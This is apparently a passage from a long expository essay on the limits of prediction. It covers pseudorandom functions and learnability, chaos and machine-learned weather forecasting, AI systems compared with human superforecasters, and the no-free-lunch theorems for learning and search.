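A cipher that is safe from faster computers can therefore still be broken by a new idea. AI companies have begun to report such ideas. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed a theoretical quantum-computer attack on the mathematics behind two American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Experts consider the attack far short of breaking either standard as used today (MeriTalk, *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*). Two days later, three US agencies announced that AI companies' discoveries affected the security of some systems in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The National Security Agency did not specify which systems (Paoletto 2026, *Tech Giants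 Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). After assessing Anthropic's results, NIST (2026), the American standards institute, said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Those standards cover public-key systems, which need algebraic structure that an attacker can study, whereas ChaCha20 has far less of this structure.

Careless use is a more common weakness. If a programmer sets the key from the clock time in seconds, an observer who knows the day has only 86,400 keys to try.

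### Functions that cannot be learned from examples

Most machine learning infers a rule from examples and applies it to new cases, rather than continuing a sequence. In the mid-1980s, Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to turn any pseudorandom generator into a pseudorandom function, a rule that learners can't infer from examples in limited time either.

Their construction uses a generator that turns 256 bits into 512, which are split into a left and a right half. To compute the function for the input 011, the algorithm runs the generator on the secret key and keeps the left half, because the first digit is 0. It then runs the generator on that half and keeps the right half, because the second digit is 1, and does the same for the third digit. The first bit of the result is the answer. An input of 128 digits takes 128 runs, although a full table of answers would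 have about 3 × 10³⁸ entries.

If the generator passes the next-bit test, no efficient learner can tell the answers from coin flips, even when it chooses the inputs itself. After studying a million examples, it would still do no better than chance on a new input. Again, some 300 examples are almost certain to determine the key, so a larger training set doesn't help. The learner lacks only a feasible way to work out the key from the examples.

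Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant extended this in 1989 to rules that look much more ordinary. One of their arguments uses RSA, a public-key cipher that encrypts a number y by raising it to a published power and keeping the remainder x after division by a published number N. Anyone can produce endless examples of the rule that determines from x whether y is odd, by choosing values of y and encrypting them. Other researchers had already proved that any efficient method of answering this question even slightly better than chance could be used to recover all of y, so a program that learned the rule from examples would break RSA.

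The rule is simple for anyone who holds the secret key, because they can decrypt quickly. Kearns and Valiant used this to show that, if ciphers such as RSA are secure, no efficient algorithm can learn every small logical formula or every shallow network of threshold units (a simple kind of neural network). This holds regardless of the form in which the learner stores what it has learned.

These are the strongest known results against learning in limited time, since they hold for typical cases and for any method. But each concerns a rule that someone designed to hide its key. The theorems do not show how common such rules are in photographs, speech or scientific measurements, and the success of machine learning on these data suggests they are uncommon there.

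### Chaos and the value of a better measurement

Even a very simple rule can be unpredictable because the forecaster lacks information rather than computing power. One such rule takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, drops any whole part, and repeats. In binary, each step shifts the digits one place to the left and drops the first, so the leading digit after each step is the next digit of the starting number. A forecaster who has measured the first 20 binary digits can predict about 20 steps and nothing after that, no matter how fast their computer is.

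Systems in which small errors grow exponentially are called chaotic. If an initial error e₀ doubles every d days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches E, the forecast horizon is

T = d · log₂(E / e₀).

A thousandfold better measurement divides e₀ by 1,000, which extends the forecast by d · log₂ 1,000, or about 10d. If errors double daily, that is about ten more days, and another ten would require a further thousandfold improvement. Similarly, for an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps, a thousandfold increase in compute raises the largest feasible n by only about 10.

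Meteorologists have long put the limit for detailed weather forecasts at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early model of the atmosphere. At that rate, an error grows sevenfold in two weeks.

In 1969 Edward Lorenz gave a reason to think that better measurements extend the horizon by less than the formula implies. Errors in small features, such as single clouds, grow much faster than errors in large storm systems, and then spread to the larger scales. The doubling time d therefore shrinks as measurements get finer. Suppose that measuring features half as large adds five days to the horizon, and that each further halving adds 0.63 times as much as the one before, a ratio that follows from a standard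 theory of turbulence. Infinitely many halvings would then add only 13.5 days in total. Researchers call this the real butterfly effect, to distinguish it from ordinary exponential growth. If this effect holds for the atmosphere, no imperfect measurement can extend the horizon beyond a fixed limit.

Later studies that Vonich and Hakim review put the limit somewhat higher, at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. One of them, from 2019, found that reducing today's initial errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days.

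### Weather models that learn from data

Physical weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes and solve the equations of motion for each. Newer models are neural networks trained on about 40 years of reconstructed weather. They learn to predict the state of the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours ahead from its current state, and repeat that step to forecast further ahead. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that these networks beat the best physical models on a wide range of common accuracy measures, using orders of magnitude less computation. Leading forecasting centres are putting them into operation. The networks still depend on physics, because a physical model helped produce their training data. They also reproduce small-scale weather poorly and fail to forecast unprecedented extremes.

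The success of neural networks contradicted Lorenz and others, who doubted that anyone could forecast the weather well from past data alone. One estimate put the training data needed at about 10³⁰ years. That figure makes sense for a method that needs a past example of the whole atmosphere in almost the same state as today. Neural networks evidently need less, presumably because they learn local patterns that recur in many places and on many days.

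Hassanzadeh and colleagues think that the networks also benefit from training data that leave out fast changes. They tested this on a standard simplified model of the atmosphere in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at coarse time steps, predicted them about seven times more accurately than a network trained on all the variables at the finest steps. Errors in the first network's forecasts grew about eight times more slowly than in the true system. This network had learned how the fast variables typically affect the slow ones without tracking them, so their rapidly growing errors did not affect its forecasts.

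Pangu-Weather, a model from the Chinese company Huawei, shows a similar pattern with real weather. The version that advances 24 hours at a time makes skilful forecasts up to 9.3 days ahead. The version that advances one hour at a time does so only up to 2.0 days ahead, and tiny errors grow in it almost as fast as in a physical model. The two versions are hard to compare directly because the hourly one takes 24 times as many steps to cover the same period and also generates small-scale detail that the data barely contain.

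The same researchers trained networks to simulate the weather backwards in time. The equations of physics are useless for this because small errors grow explosively when time is reversed. One network still reconstructed past weather with skill up to 6.5 days back, compared with 9.1 days ahead for an equivalent network that predicted forwards. Errors in such networks do not grow as errors in the real atmosphere should.

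### Testing the two-week limit with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, a machine-learned model from Google DeepMind, to look for starting conditions that give good forecasts beyond two weeks. They ran a forecast from a date in 2020 and compared it with the weather that followed. Then they calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error, adjusted the state slightly and ran the forecast again. They repeated this process hundreds of times.

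Across 732 start times, the adjustments cut the squared error of ten-day forecasts by an average of 86 per cent, and by at least 77 per cent in every case. For 61 of the dates, the researchers adjusted the starting conditions to fit 32 days of weather. Those forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days by the usual standard and had some measurable skill until day 33.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments come from the weather the model was supposed to predict. A forecaster could know only the average adjustment in advance, because the rest of each adjustment is specific to the day. Applying that average to every starting state reduces the error by just 1 to 2 per cent.

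The adjustments may also compensate for GraphCast's own faults instead of correcting errors in the measured weather. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. They conclude that the adjustments do some of both. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, so the test probably understates how much of the gain comes from correcting the weather data.

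A deeper objection is that GraphCast lacks the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of tiny errors that the two-week limit depends on. An experiment in GraphCast therefore seems a poor way to show that the atmosphere lacks it too. Vonich and Hakim reply that their forecasts matched the real atmosphere, not another run of GraphCast. They suggest that small-scale errors may affect large weather patterns only weakly, in which case the lack of a butterfly effect is only a minor defect in the model.

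That may be right, and it would matter for theory, but it would help forecasters much less. Even in GraphCast, the difference between two nearly identical starting states doubles about once a day, so by the formula above, each extra ten days of forecast requires a starting state about a thousand times more precise. Because of this, the researchers in the experiment could not usefully fit more than 14 days with 32-bit numbers, and had to switch to 64-bit numbers to fit 32 days. No network of weather stations and satellites comes close to that precision.

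### AI systems against expert forecasters

There are no equations of motion for elections or interest rates, so the best available way to judge a model's forecasts is to compare them with those of other forecasters. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a test made up entirely of questions whose answers nobody knew yet, so no model could have read the answers in its training data. At the time, the best language models did worse than superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

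By July 2026 the gap had closed or nearly closed. Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several language models with a search for recent news. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. It competed against hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth.

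Metaculus, the forecasting site that runs the Cup, also compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best bots on the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals. A negative score means the bots did worse.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
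| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest difference is far too small to show that the professionals are still better (p = 0.935). It does not show that the two are equal either, because that p-value implies a margin of error of roughly six points in each direction. Humans still took the top four places in the individual rankings. The human standard is also changing, since professionals use language models too. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's analyses, cites an experiment in which an AI assistant made people 24 to 28 per cent more accurate.

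The parity claim on ForecastBench is weaker than it sounds. The superforecasters last answered its questions in 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute extrapolates from those answers, which it admits becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are much of what makes them accurate. The objection is sound, though Good Judgment has an interest in making it because it sells superforecasters' services.

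Another problem is that many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the systems can see the market price. One earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compared every forecaster that had enough resolved market questions with a simple copy of the price. It found that 442 forecasters did worse than the copy and none did reliably better after allowing for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. When two forecasters both roughly match the market price, a tie between them is weak evidence of how their judgement compares.

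### Missing information and missing computation

ForecastBench converts its results to a scale on which always guessing even odds scores 50 per cent and perfect foresight scores 100 per cent, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains. No one knows how close to 100 per cent a forecaster could get.

The underlying measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better. If an event has probability q given what the forecaster knows, and the forecast is p, the expected score is

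q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

Better reasoning can reduce the second term to zero, but the first remains as a floor, which is 0.21 for an event with a 30 per cent chance. The floor depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose a new document would show, with equal likelihood, that the chance is really 10 per cent or 50 per cent. Reading it lowers the expected floor to 0.17, and a participant who already knows the outcome has a floor of zero. Proving a theorem about the best attainable score would therefore require a list of everything a forecaster could find out and the true probabilities of events given all of it, and nobody has either.

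One can tell missing information from missing computation by asking whether an unlimited computer with the same data would do better. Given 300 bits of ChaCha20 output, it would predict the rest, but given 20 digits of a starting number, it would still fail at the next step. Predictions of world events are limited by both information and computation. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a live test in which a system's Brier score became 3.6 times worse without access to search, which shows the effect of missing information. It also reports that prize-winning bots in a 2025 tournament made about 28 calls to a language model per question, compared with 7 for the others. This suggests that computation also helps, although the winners differed in other ways.

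In practice the two often mix. For one question, an AI system from the company Preseen read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from official PDF files, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the company. Computation made these results usable, because although they were public, few human forecasters would have had the time or the language to read them. Other facts, such as a decision a minister has not yet made, remain unavailable however much a system reads.

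Success on ordinary questions may not carry over to other kinds. In a test around November 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. The experts consulted for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

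Some events also change in response to forecasts. If traders trust a public forecast that a share price will rise tomorrow, they buy today and the price rises early. An army that learns where its enemy expects an attack can strike somewhere else, much as Legg's construction makes each symbol the opposite of the predictor's guess. More computation helps the defender only if the attacker can't see or reproduce the forecast.

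## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

An unlimited computer can predict ChaCha20's output by using the fact that some 256-bit key produced it. The no-free-lunch theorems apply to a learner or a search program that has no such information about its problem. They average its performance over every possible problem with equal weight, and under that average the cases it has seen carry no information about the others. David Wolpert published the best-known version for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready published one for optimisation in 1997.

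### Eight inputs and five labels

Suppose a learner has seen whether the three-switch lamp lights for only five of the eight settings. The lamp could be on or off at each of the three remaining settings, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules fit what the learner has seen. At each unseen setting, the lamp lights under four of these rules and stays dark under the other four, so any prediction is wrong under four. That makes 12 errors over the three unseen settings, or 1.5 per rule. Averaged over the eight rules, every learner therefore gets half of the unseen settings wrong.

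The argument holds however the learner chooses its predictions. A learner that prefers the simplest rule makes no errors under one of the eight rules, one error under three, two under three and three under one. A learner that prefers the most complicated rule has the same error counts. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves the general case by the same counting. If a rule gives one of k labels to each of n inputs, and the learner has seen the labels of m inputs, then kⁿ⁻ᵐ rules fit those labels. At every unseen input, each label is correct under exactly 1/k of these rules.

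A sixth observation would halve the list of rules, but the remaining four would still split evenly at both unseen settings. Extra computation wouldn't help either, because the learner can already list every surviving rule. So the theorem doesn't support the idea that AI progress has to come from compute, since under the uniform average neither a larger computer nor a cleverer method helps.

Checking guesses against held-out data doesn't help. Suppose the learner draws one of the eight rules at random, tests it on the sixth setting and draws again until a rule passes. The rule that passes is still as likely to be wrong as right about each of the last two settings.

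Statisticians often advise choosing from a small family of rules, since a rule from a small family is unlikely to fit many examples by luck. Ebtekar and colleagues use an example to show why this advice is incomplete. A learner sees that a rule on the numbers 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps around to 0 after 18, turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, and must predict what it does to 0. About 288 quintillion rules fit, and they split evenly among the 19 possible answers. Most people would guess that the rule returns its input, which gives 0. But x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits, and it gives 9. The first rule belongs to the family ax + b, which has 361 members, and the second to the family x³ − 4x² + ax + b, which also has 361. The second family looks contrived, but because the two are the same size, size gives no reason to prefer the first.

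Ebtekar and colleagues argue that past experience with other problems does not justify a preference for ax + b, because the theorem also applies with whole problems in place of single inputs. A learner may have seen complete tables for 100 lamps, each following one of the 256 possible rules. If every combination of rules is equally likely, the next lamp is still equally likely to follow any of the 256. The same holds for evolution in their toy model. An infinite population of creatures starts with every rule on the 19 numbers equally common. Each day the creatures face one new question, and those that answer wrongly die. After three days all the survivors have a perfect record, yet only one in 19 of them survives the fourth day, the same proportion as on the first. Selection can favour creatures that generalise well only if some rules were more common than others in the starting population.

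### Average problems and worst problems

Wolpert's 1996 theorem covers all yes-or-no classification problems. If they are weighted equally, every learner is right on an average of 50 per cent of unseen examples, as *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) summarises it. The 50 per cent figure applies only to unseen examples. If all eight settings of the lamp count, a learner that remembers the five it has seen gets 6.5 right on average, while one that ignores its data gets 4.

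Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David proved a different theorem in a 2014 textbook. It counts errors on all inputs, seen or not, and concerns one bad problem for each learner instead of an average over problems. If a learner receives at most half as many examples as there are possible inputs, then there is a problem that some rule could solve without error, but on which the learner's error rate is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

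The proof builds on the lamp argument. There are 2n equally likely inputs, and the learner sees n random examples, so at least half the inputs remain unseen. Averaged over all possible labellings, the learner is wrong on half the unseen inputs, which makes its average error at least 1/4. At least one labelling therefore gives an expected error of 1/4 or more. On that labelling, the error must be at least 1/8 with a probability of at least 1/7. If the probability were lower, the expected error would be less than 1/7 × 1 + 6/7 × 1/8 = 1/4, even if the learner were wrong on every input in those cases.

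These figures are conservative. Random sampling draws some inputs more than once, so for large n it leaves about 61 per cent of all inputs unseen, and the average error is about 30 per cent.

Another learner can solve the bad problem perfectly by ignoring its data and always giving that problem's correct labels. Each learner has its own bad problem, much as each of Legg's predictors fails on the sequence that reverses its guesses. The condition on the number of examples is easy to meet. A form with 30 yes-or-no questions has about a billion possible sets of answers, so the theorem applies to any training set of up to 500 million forms. The theorem does not show how often the bad problem would come up in practice.

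Goldblum and colleagues prove a no-free-lunch theorem for a single data set. Random labels, like coin flips, can almost never be produced by a program much shorter than the labels themselves. A small model that predicted them well would provide such a program, because the model and a short list of corrections would together reproduce the labels. For a billion random yes-or-no labels, guessing gives a loss of one bit per label. A model that takes up 100 million bits almost certainly can't bring the average loss below about 0.9 bits, even on the labels it was trained on. A larger model could do better on those labels only by storing more of them.

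### When some inputs are much more common

The textbook proof uses equally likely inputs, whereas real ones are very uneven. A few common questions, for instance, may make up much of what people ask a chatbot. Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, adapt the theorem to this case using Rényi entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. For a distribution Q and a number α between 0 and 1, it is

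H_α(Q) = ln(Σ Q(x)^α) / (1 − α),

where the sum runs over all inputs x. The exponential of H_α acts as an effective number of inputs. For 1,000 equally likely inputs it is 1,000, whatever α is. Suppose instead that one input accounts for half of all cases and a million others share the rest equally. The effective number is then about 500,000 at α = ½ and falls to 2,000 as α approaches 1.

Suzuki and Wang prove that for any learner with n examples, there is a distribution whose effective number of inputs is at most 2n, and a labelling, on which the error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The result is close to the old theorem, because the proof applies that theorem to 2n equally likely inputs and gives all the others a probability of zero. It shows that low entropy doesn't guarantee easy learning, but not that every uneven distribution with the same entropy is equally hard.

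Conversely, a companion theorem shows that once the number of examples is far above the effective number of inputs, a learner's error on new data will probably be close to its error on the training data, however large the model. The theorem covers deterministic learners that ignore the order of their examples. With that much data, most inputs in new data have already appeared in training, so the theorem explains little about success on unfamiliar inputs. The constants are also large. For 1,000 equally likely inputs and a gap of at most ten percentage points between the two errors, the formula requires more than 100 million examples. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that nobody can measure the entropy of realistic data well enough to test whether it explains the success of existing systems.

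### Search on an unknown landscape

Wolpert and Macready's *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997) studies programs that search for a point where a function has a high or low value. The function assigns one of finitely many values to each of finitely many points. A black-box searcher evaluates the function at one point at a time, using the values found so far to choose the next point. It has no other information about the function and never evaluates a point twice.

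For any two such searchers a and b, any number of steps m, and any sequence of values y₁, …, yₘ, Wolpert and Macready prove that

Σ_f P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, a) = Σ_f P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, b).

The sums run over all possible functions f, and P is the probability that the searcher sees exactly these values, in this order, on f. If the searcher makes no random choices, P is always 0 or 1, so each sum counts functions. Any score that depends only on the values seen, such as the highest one found, therefore has the same average for both searchers. A program that climbs towards higher values is no better at finding the maximum, averaged over all possible functions, than one that heads downhill.

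An example with three points and two values shows this. Points A, B and C lie in a row, each has the value 0 or 1, and the goal is to find 1s. A simple climber starts at A, then tries the neighboring point B if A is 1 or jumps to C if A is 0. Its reverse also starts at A, but jumps to C after a 1 and tries B after a 0. The table shows the first two values each one finds.

| Values at A, B, C | Climber | Reverse |
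|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each searcher finds every possible pair of values exactly twice. The climber does better on 001 and 110, where neighbouring points tend to have the same value, while its reverse does better on 010 and 101, where the values alternate.

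The proof for larger cases follows the search one point at a time. Each possible value occurs at the first point in an equal share of the functions. The next point is always new, so the functions that match the values found so far also split evenly over its possible values, whichever new point the searcher picks. With v possible values and N points, every searcher therefore finds a given sequence of m values on exactly vᴺ⁻ᵐ functions, which is two in the table.

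If some functions are more likely than others, the searchers can differ in their chance of success. The climber finds two 1s on 110 and 111, and the reverse finds two on 101 and 111. So the climber is more likely than the reverse to find two exactly when 110 is more likely than 101. Wolpert and Macready describe this geometrically, using one list of numbers for the functions on which a searcher gets the desired result and another for the probability of each function. The searcher's chance of success is the inner product of the two lists. They think years of research on the travelling-salesman problem have in effect aligned the algorithms with the kinds of map that researchers care about.

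Knowing only that some functions are more likely than others isn't enough to favor one search method. If nobody knows which functions are more likely, one can average over all possible ways of distributing the probability, and the methods again perform equally well. Wolpert and Macready conclude that a problem's structure justifies a method only when the designer knows that structure and builds it into the method.

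The no-free-lunch theorems also include a result about choosing between search methods. Suppose a user runs two search algorithms for a while and then continues with the one that has found better values. For any function being searched, this policy does no better than continuing with the worse one, when averaged over all pairs of algorithms that could have produced the same observations. That average includes a vast number of algorithms that behave arbitrarily and no programmer would write, so the result is a poor reason to ignore the track record of two real programs.

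### Closure under permutation

The tie also holds for some sets that don't include every possible function. In 2001 Chris Schumacher, Michael Vose and Darrell Whitley showed that all searchers perform the same on a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that any rearrangement of a function's values among the points gives another function in the set.

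The set 001, 010 and 100 is closed, for example. Each of these functions has exactly one 1, but knowing that the function is in this set gives no hint where the 1 is. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) notes that, in general, even knowing how many untested points have each value gives no advantage, since every arrangement of those values is equally likely. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, show that on such sets, with N points of which g are good, any searcher needs on average (N + 1)/(g + 1) evaluations to find a good one. That is two for the three functions above, about 500,000 for one good point in a million, and about 999 for a thousand good points in a million.

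By contrast, the six functions in the table whose values change at most once along the row do not form a closed set, because they include 001 but not 010. In its first two looks at each of these functions, the climber finds seven 1s in total and the reverse finds five.

Closed sets are rare. In the three-point case, one function can be rearranged into another exactly when both have the same number of 1s. The eight functions therefore fall into four groups, with zero, one, two or three 1s, and a closed set must contain all or none of each group. So 2⁴ − 1 = 15 of the 2⁸ − 1 = 255 nonempty sets are closed. Igel and Toussaint prove the general formula in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*. With eight points and two values, there are nine groups, so 511 of about 10⁷⁷ nonempty sets are closed, a fraction of roughly 4 × 10⁻⁷⁵.

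This count shows little by itself, because nobody picks a set of practical problems by drawing functions at random. Igel and Toussaint's better argument uses the fact that points in real problems usually have neighbours. For example, a set of temperature maps of a country might include only maps on which neighbouring places always differ by less than the hottest and coldest places on the most extreme map. Rearranging the temperatures on that map can put the highest next to the lowest, which breaks the rule, so the set isn't closed. A limit on the number of local minima, points lower than all their neighbours, has the same effect if some rearrangement would exceed it.

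They also extend the theorem to functions with unequal probabilities. All searchers tie if and only if any two functions that are rearrangements of each other are equally likely. For example, the three functions with one 1 could each have a probability of 30 per cent and the other five 2 per cent, and the climber would still do no better than its reverse. A probability distribution chosen at random satisfies this condition with probability zero.

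Breaking the condition may change very little, however. Removing a single function from the set of all functions on a million points breaks closure, but it gives no searcher a noticeable advantage on average. Igel and Toussaint therefore say that a violation offers the possibility of a "Free Appetizer" rather than a free lunch. To tell which searcher is better, one has to know which rearrangements are missing or unlikely, not just that the condition is violated.

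### Where the tie breaks down

Wolpert and Macready count only how many different points a search program evaluates, so a program that spends a year choosing its next point scores the same as one that takes a microsecond. If running time also counted, a program that went through the points in a fixed order would beat most others on a closed set, because it would find equally good values with almost no calculation.

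Many practical methods also evaluate the same point more than once, because they keep no record of the points they have visited. Examples are evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly alter and select candidate solutions, and simulated annealing, which makes random changes and accepts fewer bad ones over time. The theorem does not count these repeats. If they are counted, the tie disappears, as *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows. A searcher that looks at A twice finds a 1 on four of the eight three-point functions, while any searcher that looks at two different points finds a 1 on six of them. Keeping a record of visited points restores the tie but takes some memory.

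More importantly, the theorems don't cover programs that can read the problem they have to solve. A black-box searcher for the travelling-salesman problem would submit complete tours and learn only their lengths. The record-setting programs instead calculate lower bounds from the distances between cities. Wolpert and Macready exclude branch and bound, a standard method of this type, because it uses the costs of partial solutions. Conflict-driven solvers likewise read the clauses of a formula. For such programs, the function is fully specified from the start, so there are no unknown functions to average over, and their limit is the amount of computation.

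The tie can also fail when the function changes during the search. Wolpert and Macready show that searchers still tie after the first step when their results are averaged over all the ways the function could change. They may not tie under a particular kind of change. Suppose the points form a circle and all the values move one place to the right before each new look. A searcher that also moves one place to the right sees the same value every time, on every function, while one that skips ahead sees a variety of values and so has a better chance of finding a high one.

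Two search algorithms with equal average scores can still differ in how often one beats the other by a large margin. Wolpert and Macready construct such a pair for functions with three points and three values. An algorithm scores 2 if it sees the middle and highest values, 0 if it sees the lowest and middle values, and 1 otherwise. On one of the 27 functions, the first algorithm scores 2 and the second scores 0, and the reverse never happens. Their averages are equal because the first algorithm's one-point losses outnumber its one-point wins by two. A user who mainly wants to avoid losing by a large margin would have a reason to choose the first algorithm, even without knowing anything about the function.

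The same two researchers later found a broader exception in co-evolution, where candidates improve by competing with one another. In one form, a program uses practice games to select a champion, which then has to face opponents it may not have met. A small case shows how one method can be better on average over all possible problems. With two candidates and two opponents, there are four possible games and 16 equally likely tables of wins and losses. The program may play two practice games, and it succeeds if its champion can beat both opponents. One method tests the first candidate against both opponents, chooses it if it wins twice and otherwise chooses the second. It succeeds on seven of the 16 tables. Another method, which tests each candidate once against the same opponent and chooses a winner if there is one, succeeds on six.

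Both methods play the same number of different games, and every table is equally likely. The methods do not tie because a champion's success depends on games that the program may never have played, and the 1997 theorem covers only scores calculated from the values a searcher has seen. The first method does better because one loss is enough to rule a candidate out, while a candidate that has won one game could still lose its other game.

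## Why learning works despite the no-free-lunch theorems

Suppose a learner has seen a million 1s in a row and must guess the next symbol. If every possible sequence is equally likely, 0 is as good a guess as 1. Goldblum and colleagues use this example to show how extreme the assumption behind the no-free-lunch theorems is. Almost all possible sequences and tables of labels look like noise, from which nobody could learn anything. The usual reply to the theorems is that the data people collect come from a tiny, orderly minority, and that successful learners are biased towards order. There is good evidence for both claims, but researchers disagree about why anyone should expect the next problem to be orderly too.

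### How far real data compress

Random files almost never compress much, so heavy compression is evidence that a file isn't random. Goldblum and colleagues compressed two datasets with a standard program, bzip2, and added the size of the decompression code. The Amazon reviews came to 393.2 megabytes and the recorded speech to 8.36 gigabytes. They put the chance of compressing random data as much as the speech below 10 to the power −47 billion. They then shuffled the data and compressed them again, to check that the savings didn't come only from a wasteful file format. The shuffled reviews took 836.7 megabytes and the shuffled speech 9.69 gigabytes, so the original order saved 53 per cent for the text but only 14 per cent for the speech, at least with bzip2.

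The theorem for learning concerns labels, however, and an orderly photograph could still have a random label. To test the labels, the researchers used trained neural networks as compressors. If a network gives the correct label a probability p, a suitable encoding can store that label in about log₂(1/p) bits. A yes-or-no label then takes 0.15 bits if the network gives the correct answer 90 per cent, and one bit if it gives each answer 50 per cent. The total must also include the compressed network and the code that runs it. The code took about 20,000 bits in these experiments. If 100,000 labels take half a bit each and the network takes 10,000 bits, the total is 80,000 bits, compared with 100,000 for a plain list of the labels.

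The networks compressed the labels of two standard image datasets and of most of the tables tested to well below their uncompressed size. The researchers had first balanced the tables so that all labels were equally common, which ruled out savings from always guessing the most common one. But people seldom publish a dataset unless they expect its labels to be predictable, so these datasets are probably more orderly than problems in general.

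### How strongly networks favour simple rules

Goldblum and colleagues also built number sequences from formulas that use the position i, the number 2, addition, multiplication and whole-number division, such as (2 + i) × i, which begins 0, 3, 8, 15. They measured each sequence's complexity by its shortest formula and calculated how much probability versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, assigned to the sequence. For sequences of 30 tokens, the probability fell exponentially as complexity rose, much as in Solomonoff induction. The version with 175 billion parameters assigned simple sequences a higher probability than a much smaller version did.

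GPT-3 could have acquired this bias from its training text, so the researchers also tested GPT-2 models whose parameters were still random. Each model wrote sequences of ten symbols of two kinds, and the researchers measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. Ten coin flips all match about once in 512 tries. The untrained models favoured such sequences, and the frequency of a sequence fell exponentially with its complexity. Trained models had an even stronger bias. The result for untrained models shows only a tendency to repeat, which is a very limited kind of simplicity. A learner with no other bias would treat the digits of pi as noise, even though a short program can generate them.

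Another experiment used networks designed for images, which build in the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. The researchers turned each row of a table into a small picture, with one pixel per feature, and trained the network to predict the row's label. The tables covered subjects such as airline delays and clicks on web pages, and neighbouring pixels had no special connection. The networks still performed well on rows they had not seen. To explain this, the researchers used a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ if new data come from the same source as the training data:

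error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

Here K is essentially the compressed size of the trained network in bits, and n is the number of training examples. For a network of 8,000 bits and δ = 1 per cent, the added term is about 17 percentage points with 100,000 examples and 5 with a million. On the tables, such bounds accounted for most of the networks' performance. The bound also holds for random labels, but this doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorems. When there are many random yes-or-no labels, a highly compressible network gets about half of them wrong in training, so the bound is consistent with chance accuracy on new ones.

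Some practitioners take the theorems to mean that an expert must choose a suitable method for each problem. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that automatic selection is fairly safe. If someone tests 100 million models on 20,000 held-out examples and keeps the best, there is a more than 99 per cent chance that its error on new data will exceed its error on those examples by less than 3.4 percentage points. The gap is small because it depends on the logarithm of the number of models. The calculation doesn't show that any of the models is good. They also combined a small image network, which did better on small datasets, with a large one, which did better on a large dataset. With a penalty for relying on the large network, the combination did well on datasets of both sizes.

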